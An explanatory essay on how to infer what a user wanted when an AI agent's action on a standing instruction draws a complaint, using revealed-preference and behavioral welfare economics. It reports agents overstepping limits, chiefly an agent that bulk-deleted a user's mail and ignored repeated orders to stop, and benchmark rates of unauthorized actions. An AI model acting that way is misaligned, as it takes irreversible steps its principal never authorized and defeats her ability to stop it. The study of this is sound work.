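# Inferring What a User Wanted After an AI Agent Acted on Standing Instructions

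## The problem: an instruction, an action and a complaint

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that does things for a person by operating other software. It can read her mail, move her files, pay for things and close accounts. The person it acts for is its principal, a term from the law of agency. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the American Law Institute's definition, in which a principal agrees that someone else will act for her and subject to her control.

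Some of this delegation runs on standing instructions, which the principal gives once and intends to cover many later occasions that she cannot foresee. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source agent that acts for its user without waiting for a prompt. *Standing orders*, a page in OpenClaw's manual, describes such instructions as a grant of "permanent operating authority" and advises users to write down what the agent may do, what event triggers it, which steps need a human's approval, and when the agent should stop and ask.

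Then the agent acts, and the principal finds out. Her reaction is anything she then says or does about the action, including approving it, undoing it, complaining or staying silent. If her reaction conflicts with her instruction, the agent may have to work out what she wanted before choosing its next step, or an auditor may have to do so from the record months later. Neither can observe what she wanted directly, so both must infer it from the same limited evidence of her instruction, some choices and an objection. Economists study a version of this problem in behavioral welfare economics, which examines how to rank options for people whose choices conflict.

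### The subscription case

The following case is invented. In January, a user who has just seen her card bill writes to her agent, "Cancel any subscription I have not used for 60 days." In February, the agent sends her a summary of one unused subscription and offers three options: cancel it (c), keep it (k), or pause it and notify her (p). She picks p. In April, a different subscription, a language course, has gone unused for 63 days, and the agent cancels it without telling her. She was paying an old rate of 12 dollars a month, and rejoining costs 18 dollars a month. When she finds out, she says that she never wanted that one cancelled.

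The January instruction includes two items from OpenClaw's checklist, a scope (any subscription) and a trigger (60 days without use). It lacks an approval step and a rule about when to ask. Most people looking at a card bill would presumably write it the same way.

Money alone does not settle whether the cancellation was a mistake, because the amount she saves or loses depends on whether she rejoins the course and how long she stays. If she rejoins after *m* months, the cancellation has saved her 12*m* dollars, but she then pays 6 dollars a month more than before, so she loses money overall only if she stays for more than 2*m* months. After a three-month break, she would break even six months after rejoining. If she never rejoins, the agent has saved her 12 dollars a month for good. Her 63 days without a login are weak evidence of whether she would return and stay.

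### A case with nothing to infer

Many agent failures raise no such puzzle. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her message, quoted on Willison's (2026) software blog, ended with "don't action until I tell you to." The agent began deleting mail in bulk. She ordered it to stop three times within a few minutes, but it kept going, and she ran to the computer to shut it down. Ahmed's (2026) *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* reports that she had first tried the arrangement on a small test inbox. Yue said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary so that the model can keep working, and that her instruction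 was lost in the process. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent later told her she had a right to be upset and said it would add her request as a permanent rule.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode with a different inbox and an agent given the same kind of order. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted mail without approval in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had omitted the user's constraint. When the researchers restated the constraint in the next message, the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions.

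Yue's agent failed mostly because it forgot her instruction and partly because it disobeyed her orders to stop, not because it misinterpreted her. Her instruction, her orders to stop and her complaint are consistent, so an auditor can tell what she wanted just by reading the log. A better memory in the agent would have helped Yue a good deal, but it wouldn't help the woman with the language course, whose agent had her exact instruction and acted on it.

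### Three questions inside one

"What did she really want?" sounds like a single question, but it runs together at least three:

1. What had she authorized? Which actions, that is, had she permitted the agent to take?
2. What did she intend when she wrote the January sentence?
3. Which outcome is better for her, by the standard of her own choices?

In Yue's case, every answer goes against the agent, so the difference between the questions is hard to see. In other cases the answers differ, most visibly on authorization and outcome. Zhang and colleagues open with a user who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has already archived some threads and deleted a few promotions. She has lost nothing of value and might well have approved every deletion, but she had only asked for suggestions.

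Each of the 286 tasks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark pairs an instruction with criteria for completing it and a separate list of actions that lie outside it. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task, so completing the task was no sign that an agent had stayed within bounds. Someone has to set those bounds beforehand, and the simulated user has a fixed intent. The researchers acknowledge that real principals, like the user in the subscription case, may give incomplete or inconsistent instructions and change their preferences.

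A person can also want something she never authorized. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the day's tasks. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight. The assigned tasks did not include it, and 98 of the 109 people who received the request allowed it. The gap runs the other way too: booking a ride to the airport may be part of the task, while the traveller would still like the agent to ask before it spends her money. Yan therefore scores task authorization and personal preference separately. (A click on "allow" is weak evidence of preference, admittedly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated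 approvals may reflect fatigue.)

The agent has a good case that it was authorized in April, since "any subscription" includes a language course and 63 is more than 60. The weak spot in that case is her choice of p in February, which could be a sign that she wanted a say before any subscription ended. But she chose p for one other subscription, and it is a stretch to read that as amending the whole rule.

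Her intention is less clear. Someone who writes a rule straight after reading a bill probably means to stop paying for things she has forgotten about. She may not have thought of the course or the price of rejoining it. Her complaint that she never wanted that one cancelled is a claim about intention, and it can be true even though she authorized the action, because a general rule permits cases its author never pictured. The complaint is also about one cancellation, so it doesn't show whether she would reject the rule behind it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users mark whether they object to a single action or to the rule.

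The evidence about what is better for her is mixed. The January evidence supports cancelling, her complaint supports keeping, and the February evidence supports a pause, while the price comparison depends on whether she goes back. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) borrows a formula from Gabriel and colleagues, under which an agent is aligned with its user if it benefits her when she asks it to and in the way she expects. The April cancellation matches what she asked for reasonably well but what she expected poorly, and it is still unclear whether it benefits her.

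The auditor mainly needs to know whether the user authorized the action. The agent is accused of doing something it had no permission to do, and finding that the user would have been happier with the course does not prove this. Her intention matters to the audit as a guide to what her words covered, much as it does when a court decides how far a human agent's authority extended.

The agent also needs authorization, which limits what it may do, but permission to cancel doesn't give it a reason to cancel rather than pause or ask. To choose among the permitted actions, it needs to know which outcome is better for her, judged by her own choices. It needs to know this again after the complaint, when the next subscription reaches 60 days, and it still needs authorization then. Suppose the agent concludes that she is better off with the course and rejoins at 18 dollars a month. Even if it is right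 about her interests, it has committed her money without an instruction that covers doing so. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) treats user permissions and alignment with a user's intent as related but distinct for a similar reason, which is that malicious customers could easily exploit a customer service agent if each customer's wishes determined what it was allowed to do.

### Revealed preference and the weak axiom

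The traditional tool for judging what is better for her is revealed preference, which infers that someone prefers *x* to *y* if she chooses *x* when *y* is available. It is attractive because choices, unlike most states of mind, leave records. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, lists three reasons why choices might guide judgments about a person's welfare. Choices may be good proxies for her well-being. A general policy of deferring to choice may make people better off, even if some choices are poor. Or a choice may deserve respect as a choice.

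All of this needs choices that hang together, and the usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* gives, if a person chooses *x* when *y* is available, then there can be no set containing both from which she chooses *y* and not *x*. Two lines are enough to break it:

- From {tea, coffee} she chooses tea.
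- From {tea, coffee, juice} she chooses coffee.

Tea beats coffee on the short menu and loses to it on the long one, and the arrival of juice, which she does not even pick, is no reason for the two to swap places. The subscription case, with January and April both read as choices between cancelling and keeping the course, looks like this:

- January: from {c, k} she chooses c.
- April: from {c, k} she chooses k.

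Here the menus are identical, so the violation is clear. Bernheim calls this a choice reversal, meaning that a person picks different things in two decision problems even though both things were available each time. Indifference doesn't explain it well here, because someone who doesn't care either way might pick c one month and k another, but she would have no reason to complain about getting c.

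In February she chose p from {c, k, p}. That choice fits both the ranking p, c, k, which agrees with January, and the ranking p, k, c, which agrees with April. (January's choice of c does not count against p, because on this reading a pause was not available then.) February's choice therefore doesn't show whether she prefers cancelling or keeping, and it concerned another subscription anyway. It does point to p, which is at the top of both rankings. Economists make this idea exact with a relation written P*, which holds of *x* over *y* when a person never chooses *y* in any counted situation where *x* is also available.

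*Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone, 2023) explains what is lost when choices violate the axiom. Choices that satisfy it yield a complete and transitive ranking that also rationalizes them, meaning that the person always picks the option ranked highest. When choices violate the axiom, one of these guarantees fails, but the violation alone does not show which. An agent therefore has no usable ranking of c and k for her in April, because counting both months puts cancelling above keeping and keeping above cancelling.

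One could explain the reversal by denying that she faced the same options twice. Perhaps cancelling with the card bill in front of her is, for her, a different option from cancelling in April. Economists would normally treat the bill as an ancillary condition, something that may influence a choice without being part of what is chosen, but it is logically possible to make it part of the option. Bernheim objects that if her well-being can depend on the circumstances of a choice as well as on what she chooses, any reversal is consistent, and her choices no longer show which circumstances leave her better off. We could then infer nothing about April from her choice in January.

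It seems more promising to question whether both events were choices between c and k. In January she made a rule for a whole class of subscriptions without looking at each one, and she may not have thought of the course at all. In April the agent had already closed the account, and she faced a price of 18 dollars to reopen it. If either event was not a choice between cancelling and keeping this course, the contradiction disappears, but the agent can no longer easily infer what she prefers from what she chose. It then has to ask how much it can infer about the course from a January sentence that didn't mention it.

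## What instructions and choices reveal about preferences

An agent that infers its user's preferences from her behavior usually takes four things for granted:

- She picked what she thought was best for her, rather than what she felt she ought to pick.
- Her ranking of two options stays the same when other options appear beside them.
- She knew what she was choosing between.
- Her well-being depends on what she ends up with, whoever chose it and however they chose it.

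Economists and philosophers have disputed all four assumptions, and each looks doubtful at some point in the subscription case. AI researchers adopted them from economics. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) identify these assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from her behavior, and in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its output. Both methods treat a person as maximizing some reward, with some noise, although one often cannot tell her goals from her errors by her behavior alone.

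### Choosing from duty or by rule

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objects that revealed-preference theorists define a person's utility as higher for whatever she chooses. Anyone who chooses consistently then counts as maximizing her own utility, even a "raving altruist". Sen thinks this presumes too little, because choices are not the only evidence of what people want, and also too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be just one.

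He calls the hard case commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes someone ill, and she acts to stop it, she acts from sympathy and is better off for it. If the knowledge leaves her no worse off, but she thinks torture is wrong and acts to stop it, knowing that this is worse for her than doing nothing, she acts from commitment.

Following a rule can also make people's choices a poor guide to their preferences. Sen (1973) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*. The police question two prisoners separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither confesses than if both do. If each follows a code of silence, an observer who infers preferences from choices will conclude that each cares about the other's sentence. But they may care only about their own and follow the code because it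 serves them both.

The January sentence could be a commitment of this kind. Perhaps she had promised her partner to cut their spending, and would have kept the promise even if it meant giving up things she would miss. The promise would then give the agent more reason to take the instruction seriously, but would make the instruction weaker evidence of what she enjoys or would benefit from.

In reply to Sen, Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, uses "preference" for a person's ranking of options with everything she considers relevant taken into account, including duties. A choice made from commitment then does reveal a preference, but her preferences may no longer be a good guide to her welfare. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer give a different reply in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They treat utility as just a summary of what a person chooses, so calling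 *x* better for her means only that she would choose it. In their view, economists use the term to study markets and institutions, and have no business improving anyone's aims. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, calls theirs the most infamous endorsement of the view that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice.

Gul and Pesendorfer's definition is coherent, and it may be all that someone forecasting the demand for language courses needs. It is less useful to the agent in April. If "better for her" just means "what she would choose", what is better for her depends on whether the agent uses her January choice or her April choice, and the definition doesn't specify which.

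### Menus that change the choice

In the tea and coffee example, the arrival of juice made someone switch from tea to coffee for no apparent reason. A dinner guest in Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, makes the same pattern of choices and has a good reason:

- From {nothing, an apple} she takes nothing, because it is the last apple in the basket and taking it would be rude.
- From {nothing, an apple, another apple} she takes an apple.

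Both women violate the weak axiom. An observer has to know something about manners to tell the polite one from the muddled one. Sen concludes that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

The usual answer is to redescribe the options so that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples count as different options. That seems right for the guest, but Bernheim's objection about the card bill showed that redescription needs a limit. Beck reports that the philosopher Roberto Fumagalli proposed allowing a feature into the description if it can be shown that the person's preferences track it. To apply this test, an observer must already know a good deal about the person's preferences before inferring them from her choices.

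People can also learn from a menu. In February the agent offered to pause a subscription, and she may not have known until then that it could. If she had known in January, she might have written "pause" instead of "cancel". Her choice of p would then express what she wanted in January better than "cancel" did. Another explanation is that she chose p because it was the middle option. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, point to a large literature in psychology and marketing on how the set of available options influences the way people rank them, and a pause is easy to pick for someone who would rather not decide between cancelling and keeping. The agent cannot tell from one choice in February which explanation is true.

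### What the chooser believed

Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because he mistakes it for avocado cream. His choice doesn't show that he likes wasabi by the spoonful or that he would do it again. Beck uses this example, from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, to present Hausman's 2000 argument that preferences cannot simply be choices, because a choice reveals a preference only to someone who also knows what the chooser believed about the options.

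The user's beliefs matter here because rejoining the course would cost her 18 dollars a month. She may have assumed in January that she could rejoin anything at the price she was already paying. If so, she chose to stop paying 12 dollars a month with the option of rejoining at 12. The agent's cancellation left her with the option of rejoining at 18, and she has never chosen that over keeping the course.

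Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that beliefs matter but denies that this refutes the theory. She argues that economists need only a "limited mentalism" about the options. As Beck explains her two conditions, the description of the options should match what the person believes about them and their consequences. It should also include any feature that would change the person's choice if they believed it was present or absent. Once an economist has described the options this way, a preference can still be just a pattern in the person's choices.

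Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces preferences, because believing in a feature would not change her choice unless she cared about it. On his reading, Thoma's economist has to look for the same information as someone who asks about preferences directly, and merely calls it something else. The disagreement may therefore be largely about labels. Under either account, the agent has to know whether the higher price would have changed her mind in January, which the log does not record.

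Beck uses another of Thoma's examples for his own argument. A woman drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before an important meeting, to calm her nerves. Someone who has watched her only on ordinary days will conclude that she always prefers coffee, which fits every choice they have seen but will be wrong before her next important meeting. Beck takes this as a reason to treat preferences as states that produce choices, rather than as summaries of the choices already seen. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) similarly compares mental states to electrons, which physicists also cannot observe directly. An agent that had watched its user let a dozen free trials lapse could make the same mistake about a course with an old rate attached.

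A choice based on a false belief can still be evidence of what a person prefers, if the observer can find out what the belief was. Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate this with bets on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, a woman chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Money is presumably worth the same to her whichever side lands, so she must think that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy. Later, again after three heads, she chooses a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. An observer who knows about her fallacy can see that she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges in the case she thinks is likelier. Her choice therefore reveals that she prefers oranges, even though the other bet offered more of them at the same odds.

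An agent could try something similar. If the user has cancelled and rejoined other services, and seemed surprised when the price went up, the agent has some evidence of what she believed in January.

### When it matters who chose

Kőszegi and Rabin raise a problem that would remain even if the user were perfectly rational and the agent had seen her choose from every possible menu: her choices would not show which menus leave her better off. Let *h*(*x*|*X*) be how well off she is when she picks *x* from the menu *X*. Her choice from *X* shows only that *h* is higher for the option she picked than for anything else on that menu. If we take any *h* that fits all her choices and add the same large enough number to it for every option on some menu *Z*, the new *h* fits her choices equally well, but *Z* is now the menu that leaves her best off.

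Choices alone can therefore never show which situations are better for her. To infer that, the observer has to add an assumption. Economists normally assume that *h*(*x*|*X*) = *h*(*x*|*Y*), meaning that an option is worth the same to her whichever menu it comes from. No choice she makes can confirm that assumption by itself.

Bernheim gives a natural example of Kőszegi and Rabin's theorem, which they call trivial once stated and which may look like a trick when a million is added by hand. A man can split a cash prize equally with a partner or keep all of it, and he splits it because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might still have been happier if someone else had given him the whole prize, because then he wouldn't have felt guilty. Here is the same example with invented numbers for two men, each of whom loses 20 points to guilt if he keeps everything when he could have shared.

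| What happens | A man who would rather have it all | A man who would rather share |
|---|---|---|
| He could do either, and shares | 5 | 10 |
| He could do either, and keeps everything | 10 − 20 = −10 | 5 − 20 = −15 |
| Someone else gives him everything | 10 | 5 |

Both men share whenever they can, so their choices look identical. But if each were forced to take the whole prize, one would be better off than if he had shared it, and the other would be worse off.

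Bernheim explains that asking each man whether he would like someone else to impose the unfair division does not reveal his preference. A man who says yes has brought the division about, so he is responsible for it and still feels guilty. Both men therefore say no.

Gul and Pesendorfer's earlier work on temptation also relies on choices between menus. Someone who would pick {apple} over {candy, apple} seems to reveal that having candy around bothers her. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that this inference holds only if she has no feelings about choosing a menu. A person who feels weak whenever she restricts her own options will never give up the candy, though she would be happier if somebody else took it away. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) found this kind of problem in a laboratory experiment on how people redistribute money. Revealed-preference methods, including those that use choices between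 menus, mismeasured welfare, and happiness and satisfaction were not sufficient measures of it either.

An agent is in the position of the person who imposes the division. Bernheim considers the assumption that a user gets the same well-being from an outcome whether she or someone acting for her selects it. If so, the agent should simply copy what she would have chosen. But this assumption excludes the possibility that she is better off for escaping responsibility, which is surely one of the reasons people delegate. Perhaps cancelling the course herself would have felt like giving up on the language, so she would never have done it and is better off now that it is done. Or she may have been ready to cancel, and mind only that nobody asked her. An agent that knew every choice she would make for herself still could not tell these two cases apart.

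I don't think this should stop an agent from learning from choices in general, and neither do Kőszegi and Rabin. They consider the extra assumptions mostly reasonable and advise worrying only where there is a specific reason to doubt them.

 A forgotten free trial gives no such reason. A half-finished language course might, because people attach some pride to learning a language.

### A rule chosen before its cases

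The January sentence can be read as her choice of a rule, made before she knew which subscriptions it would cancel. Suppose she expected it to cancel ten. She had forgotten nine of them, and cancelling each was worth 100 dollars to her. She would miss the tenth, and losing it would cost her the equivalent of 200 dollars. The rule is then worth 9 × 100 − 200 = 700 dollars to her, so she does well to adopt it even if she knows it will get one case wrong. Writing it reveals, at most, that she preferred this rule to no rule, so the agent cannot infer that she preferred cancelling in each of the ten cases. Listing exceptions takes time and some foresight, so the lack of one for the course is only weak evidence that she did not want one.

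Her instruction is also a statement, so it can convey things that a choice alone cannot. The words "I have not used" indicate why she wanted the subscriptions cancelled, and knowing the reason helps with cases she did not foresee. This is the sort of evidence Sen had in mind when he complained that revealed preference presumes too little. Economists often distrust what people say they want, because saying it commits them to nothing. Her instruction is better evidence than a survey answer in this respect, since she knew the agent would act on it with her money.

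When people state what they want, they leave things out. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover, which he would have ruled out if he had thought of it. Ellis and Huang studied whether an agent learns more from what people write or from their past choices.

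### Past choices against written prompts

The researchers recruited American adults online and kept 267 of the 296 who finished, dropping those who had written useless prompts or pasted text into them. Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still in view, the subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them. Finally, the subject chose from 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to grade the agents.

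Two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, tried to predict the new choices. One saw the subject's 13 earlier choices, and the other saw only the subject's written prompt. Subjects had a reason to write carefully because their bonus might depend on an agent's choices for them. The match rate is the share of new choices that an agent predicted correctly.

| What the predictor had to go on | Average match rate |
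|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices between easy pairs | 68% |
| The subject's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, in a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

Past choices did better than prompts by a statistically significant but small margin of three percentage points, or less than half a question out of 13. Only two choices were needed to match a prompt if they came from the harder pairs, or from pairs designed to detect departures from standard theory.

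Ellis and Huang attribute the gap mostly to how people write. The prompts Claude wrote did about as well as the choices, so text can convey the information. Those prompts were also more than six times as long as the human ones and mentioned expected value more.

Choices worked better than prompts for 46% of subjects, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had a larger advantage among people whose choices violated the standard theory most often. In a typical violation, a person takes a sure prize over an 80% chance of a bigger one, but then takes a 20% chance of the bigger prize over a 25% chance of the smaller one, although the second pair just divides both probabilities by four. Each additional pattern of this kind was associated with a match rate 4.1 points lower for prompts and 2.6 points lower for choices. The two sources did about equally well among people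 who showed no such patterns.

Subjects were poor judges of which agent served them better. Ellis and Huang asked each subject to choose one of the two agents to make the decisions. Excluding ties, 56% chose the more accurate agent, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most had chosen the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their expectations were at fault. A user's confidence that her instructions are clear is therefore weak evidence that they are.

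The lottery choices do not show that two clicks like the one in February are as informative about her preferences as the January sentence. Those choices resembled the ones they predicted, but her February choice was about a different subscription and included an option that the agent did not offer in April.

### Which source deserves authority

When the agent with the choices and the agent with the prompt made different predictions, Ellis and Huang looked at what a model predicted with both sources. Claude's prediction matched the prompt-based one in 67% of these cases. GPT-5.4, which they used to check their results, did so in 49%. They suggest that Anthropic's training methods put more weight on a user's stated goals than OpenAI's do, but the experiment does not test this. Whatever the cause, two agents with the same record of the same user could treat her language course differently because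 they run on different models. An auditor would want to know whether anyone had decided which source should take priority, or had left that to the model.

The match rates cannot settle which source should prevail, because the design treats the later choices as the truth. Suppose a subject writes "always take the higher average payment", then picks a lottery with a lower one because the arithmetic was hard. The agent that reads the prompt follows the rule and fails to match the choice. If the subject made the same mistake in the first round, the agent that sees those choices may learn the mistake and get a match by repeating it. Yet the subject, on seeing both, might well say that the rule was right and the choice was an error. Other experimenters have asked people directly to reconcile their rules with their choices. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear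 when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because the person is impatient in the moment.

Correctly predicting her choice does not give the agent permission to make it, and neither does being right about her interests. The agent has authority because she used the January sentence to tell it what to do, and it would have that authority even if the sentence predicted her choices rather badly. Her words therefore come first in determining what she had authorized, and her choices help mainly in working out what those words covered.

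Neither source automatically takes priority in determining what is better for her. Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* proposes a way to use both. An observer should ask the person which choices she would want herself to repeat at the time of the evaluation, and defer only to those. In his example, Norah's snack choices conflict, and a week later she reports that she would want herself to take the Snickers over the apple in either situation. The observer then counts her choice of the Snickers and disregards her choice of the apple.

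The proposal suits Norah because she has one question to answer, while the user with the language course has two. If asked in April, that user might say that she would write the January sentence again and that she would not cancel the course.

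## Ranking options when a person's choices conflict

Suppose the user would write the January sentence again but would not cancel the course. An observer could decide that only one of those choices shows what she truly prefers, or could accept both and conclude less about her. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, work out how much an observer who accepts both can still conclude.

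*Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2007) starts from the principle that it is better to give a person what he would choose for himself than what somebody else would choose for him. This is a natural principle for anyone acting on another person's behalf. It assumes only that choices deserve respect as choices, whether or not they reveal a deeper preference.

Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, goes further and doubts that there is a deeper preference to reveal. He thinks people add up their pleasures and worries only when they have to choose something or answer a question, and that the weight they give each one can depend on the circumstances. If he is right, the user may have had no view about the language course until April, so there may have been no true preference in January for an agent to infer.

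### Describing a choice

Bernheim and Rangel write a choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options open to the person, given the information available to her. *d* is the ancillary condition, such as the time of the choice, how the options are presented, or which option is labeled "status quo". In January, *X* contains c and k, and possibly p, while *d* includes the card bill she had just seen.

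The choice correspondence *C*(*X*, *d*) is the set of options she would be willing to choose in that situation. It usually contains one option, but contains more if she would happily take any of several. It also covers situations she has never faced, so an observer has to fill in much of it with a theory of how she behaves.

The observer then settles on a welfare-relevant domain, *G*, which is the set of situations whose choices will count as guidance. It might leave out a choice that she made under a misunderstanding, for instance. Bernheim and Rangel assume two things about the counted situations:

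- Every finite set of options appears in at least one of them.
- In each of them, there is something she would be willing to choose.

These assumptions are mild for a theory of behavior, which can cover any imaginable menu, but they are much harder to meet with a log of three messages.

### Unambiguous choice

The relation *x* P* *y* holds if, for every (*X*, *d*) in *G* with both *x* and *y* in *X*, *y* is not in *C*(*X*, *d*). If she chooses *y* even once in such a situation, *x* P* *y* does not hold. P* coincides with ordinary revealed preference when all her choices are consistent, but leaves some pairs unranked when they conflict.

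Bernheim gives the example of a woman who always picks an apple over any other fruit, and never picks an orange when she can have a pear or a banana. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on how someone presents it. An observer can say that she is better off with a pear than an orange, but not whether she is better off with a banana than a pear. The same approach gives ranges for sums of money. If the least a man would accept for his football tickets varies between 50 and 60 dollars with the framing, an observer can say only that using them is worth between 50 and 60 dollars to him.

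An option is a weak welfare optimum in *X* if nothing else in *X* is unambiguously chosen over it. There can be several, including options the person never picks from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers just one other flavor, but buys nothing when it offers thirty. Buying nothing may be best for her when there are thirty, because that is what she chose, or strawberry may be best, because she chose it over each alternative when the decision was manageable. Both are weak optima in the large set, and we can't tell from her choices alone which is better.

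### Why this relation and not another

P* cannot form a cycle. Suppose it did, with *x* P* *y*, *y* P* *z* and *z* P* *x*. Some counted situation offers exactly {*x*, *y*, *z*}, because every finite set appears in one. In that situation she would not choose *y*, because *x* is available, or *z*, because *y* is available, or *x*, because *z* is available. She would therefore be unwilling to choose any of the three, which contradicts the assumption that she is always willing to choose something. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

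When a user's preferences form a circle, every option loses to another, so the agent has no best option to choose. An agent that trusted such a ranking could also be exploited through a money pump, in which someone offers it a series of supposed improvements, charges the user a little for each, and brings her back to the option she started with.

The proof depends on her choice from the full set, as an example from Bernheim and Rangel shows:

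- From {*x*, *y*} she chooses *x*.
- From {*y*, *z*} she chooses *y*.
- From {*x*, *z*} she chooses *z*.
- From {*x*, *y*, *z*} she chooses *x*.

Here *x* P* *y* and *y* P* *z*, but P* does not rank *x* and *z*, because she has chosen each when the other was available. P* is therefore not transitive, though *x* is still the only optimum in the full set. But if an observer knows only her choices from the three pairs, the ranking is circular, and every option in the full set looks improvable.

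P* also never overrules a counted choice. If she chooses *y* from a set, nothing in that set can be unambiguously chosen over *y*, because she chose *y* when all of it was available. Other relations have this property too, including one that ranks nothing and is therefore useless. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs than P*. Suppose another relation puts *x* above *y* and P* does not. Then she must have chosen *y* in some counted situation where *x* was available. The other relation would imply that she could have done better there by taking *x*, so it overrules her choice.

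Bernheim later showed that P* is the only welfare ranking that meets three conditions. It has no cycles, it puts *x* above *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, and it never ranks an available option above the one she picked in a counted choice.

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a parallel theory in *(A, f)*. They pair a set of options *A* with a frame *f*, which is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples include the order of names on a ballot, the default in an online purchase, and a picture of a casino table on the front of a holiday catalogue. Their ranking puts *x* above *y* if the person chooses *x* from the pair {*x*, *y*} in every frame. Because it uses only choices from pairs, it can rank pairs that P* does not, but it needs an extra condition to rule out cycles. In the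 example with *x*, *y* and *z*, the ranking is cyclic even when the observer knows all four choices.

The theorems are sound, but they don't show that an observer ought to defer to every counted choice. Salant and Rubinstein consider it a strong assumption to equate what people choose with what is good for them, and regard the two as independent in principle. Elsewhere, they claim that Bernheim and Rangel's approach gives the wrong answer about people who choose from lists. Bernheim replies in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that they skipped a step. If there is evidence that people stop reading partway down a list, he says, the observer should use it to decide which choices count before working out P*. His reply is fair, but it means that the observer has to do much of the analysis before applying the theorems.

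### Which features belong to the option

Redescribing the options must have a limit, or past choices are no guide to new ones. Bernheim and Rangel suggest setting that limit by imagining that the person delegates the decision to someone else. A condition that concerns only what she experiences stays the same when she delegates, so it can be part of the option, while one that concerns the act of choosing changes because someone else is now choosing, so it should be treated as ancillary.

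Suppose a planner has to give someone a red car or a green one. He can sensibly ask which she would choose, because red is the same color whoever picks it. Now suppose a man picks *x* over *y* on the day but *y* over *x* the day before. To learn anything from these choices, the planner has to treat *x* and *y* as the options and accept that the choices conflict. Describing the options as "*x*, chosen by him on the day" and "*x*, chosen by him the day before" would remove the conflict, but the planner cannot supply either of these, as he can a red car. He can supply only "*x*, chosen by the planner", and the man's choices are no guide to that.

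Most features of the subscription case are easy to sort this way. The card bill is ancillary because it influenced her when she chose but is not in front of her when the agent decides. The 18 dollars she would pay to rejoin the course is part of the option because she would pay it no matter who had cancelled. Which subscription is cancelled is also part of the option, since losing a language course is a different experience from losing a news site.

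Which option was the default is also ancillary, but attachment to the default cannot explain her reversal, because she went against the default both times. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who values each option *x* at *u*(*x*), adds a bonus *β*(*x*) if *x* is the default, and keeps the default unless another option's value exceeds that total. In January the course was running, so keeping it was the default, and choosing c requires *u*(c) > *u*(k) + *β*(k). In April the agent had already closed the account, so cancelling was the default, and choosing k requires *u*(k) > *u*(c) + *β*(c). Adding the inequalities gives 0 > *β*(k) + *β*(c), which is impossible if the bonuses are positive.

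### Being asked first

The delegation test is harder to apply to whether the agent asks her before it acts, which she may well care about.

Suppose the agent tells her that it will cancel the course tomorrow, and then does so. The message may annoy her, but the agent still makes the decision, so the notice is part of what she experiences. "Cancel with notice" and "cancel in silence" are then different options, and the agent could learn from her choices which she prefers. But suppose the agent asks her whether to cancel, and does whatever she answers. Whether she is asked now determines who decides, so it is a condition of choice and therefore ancillary under the test.

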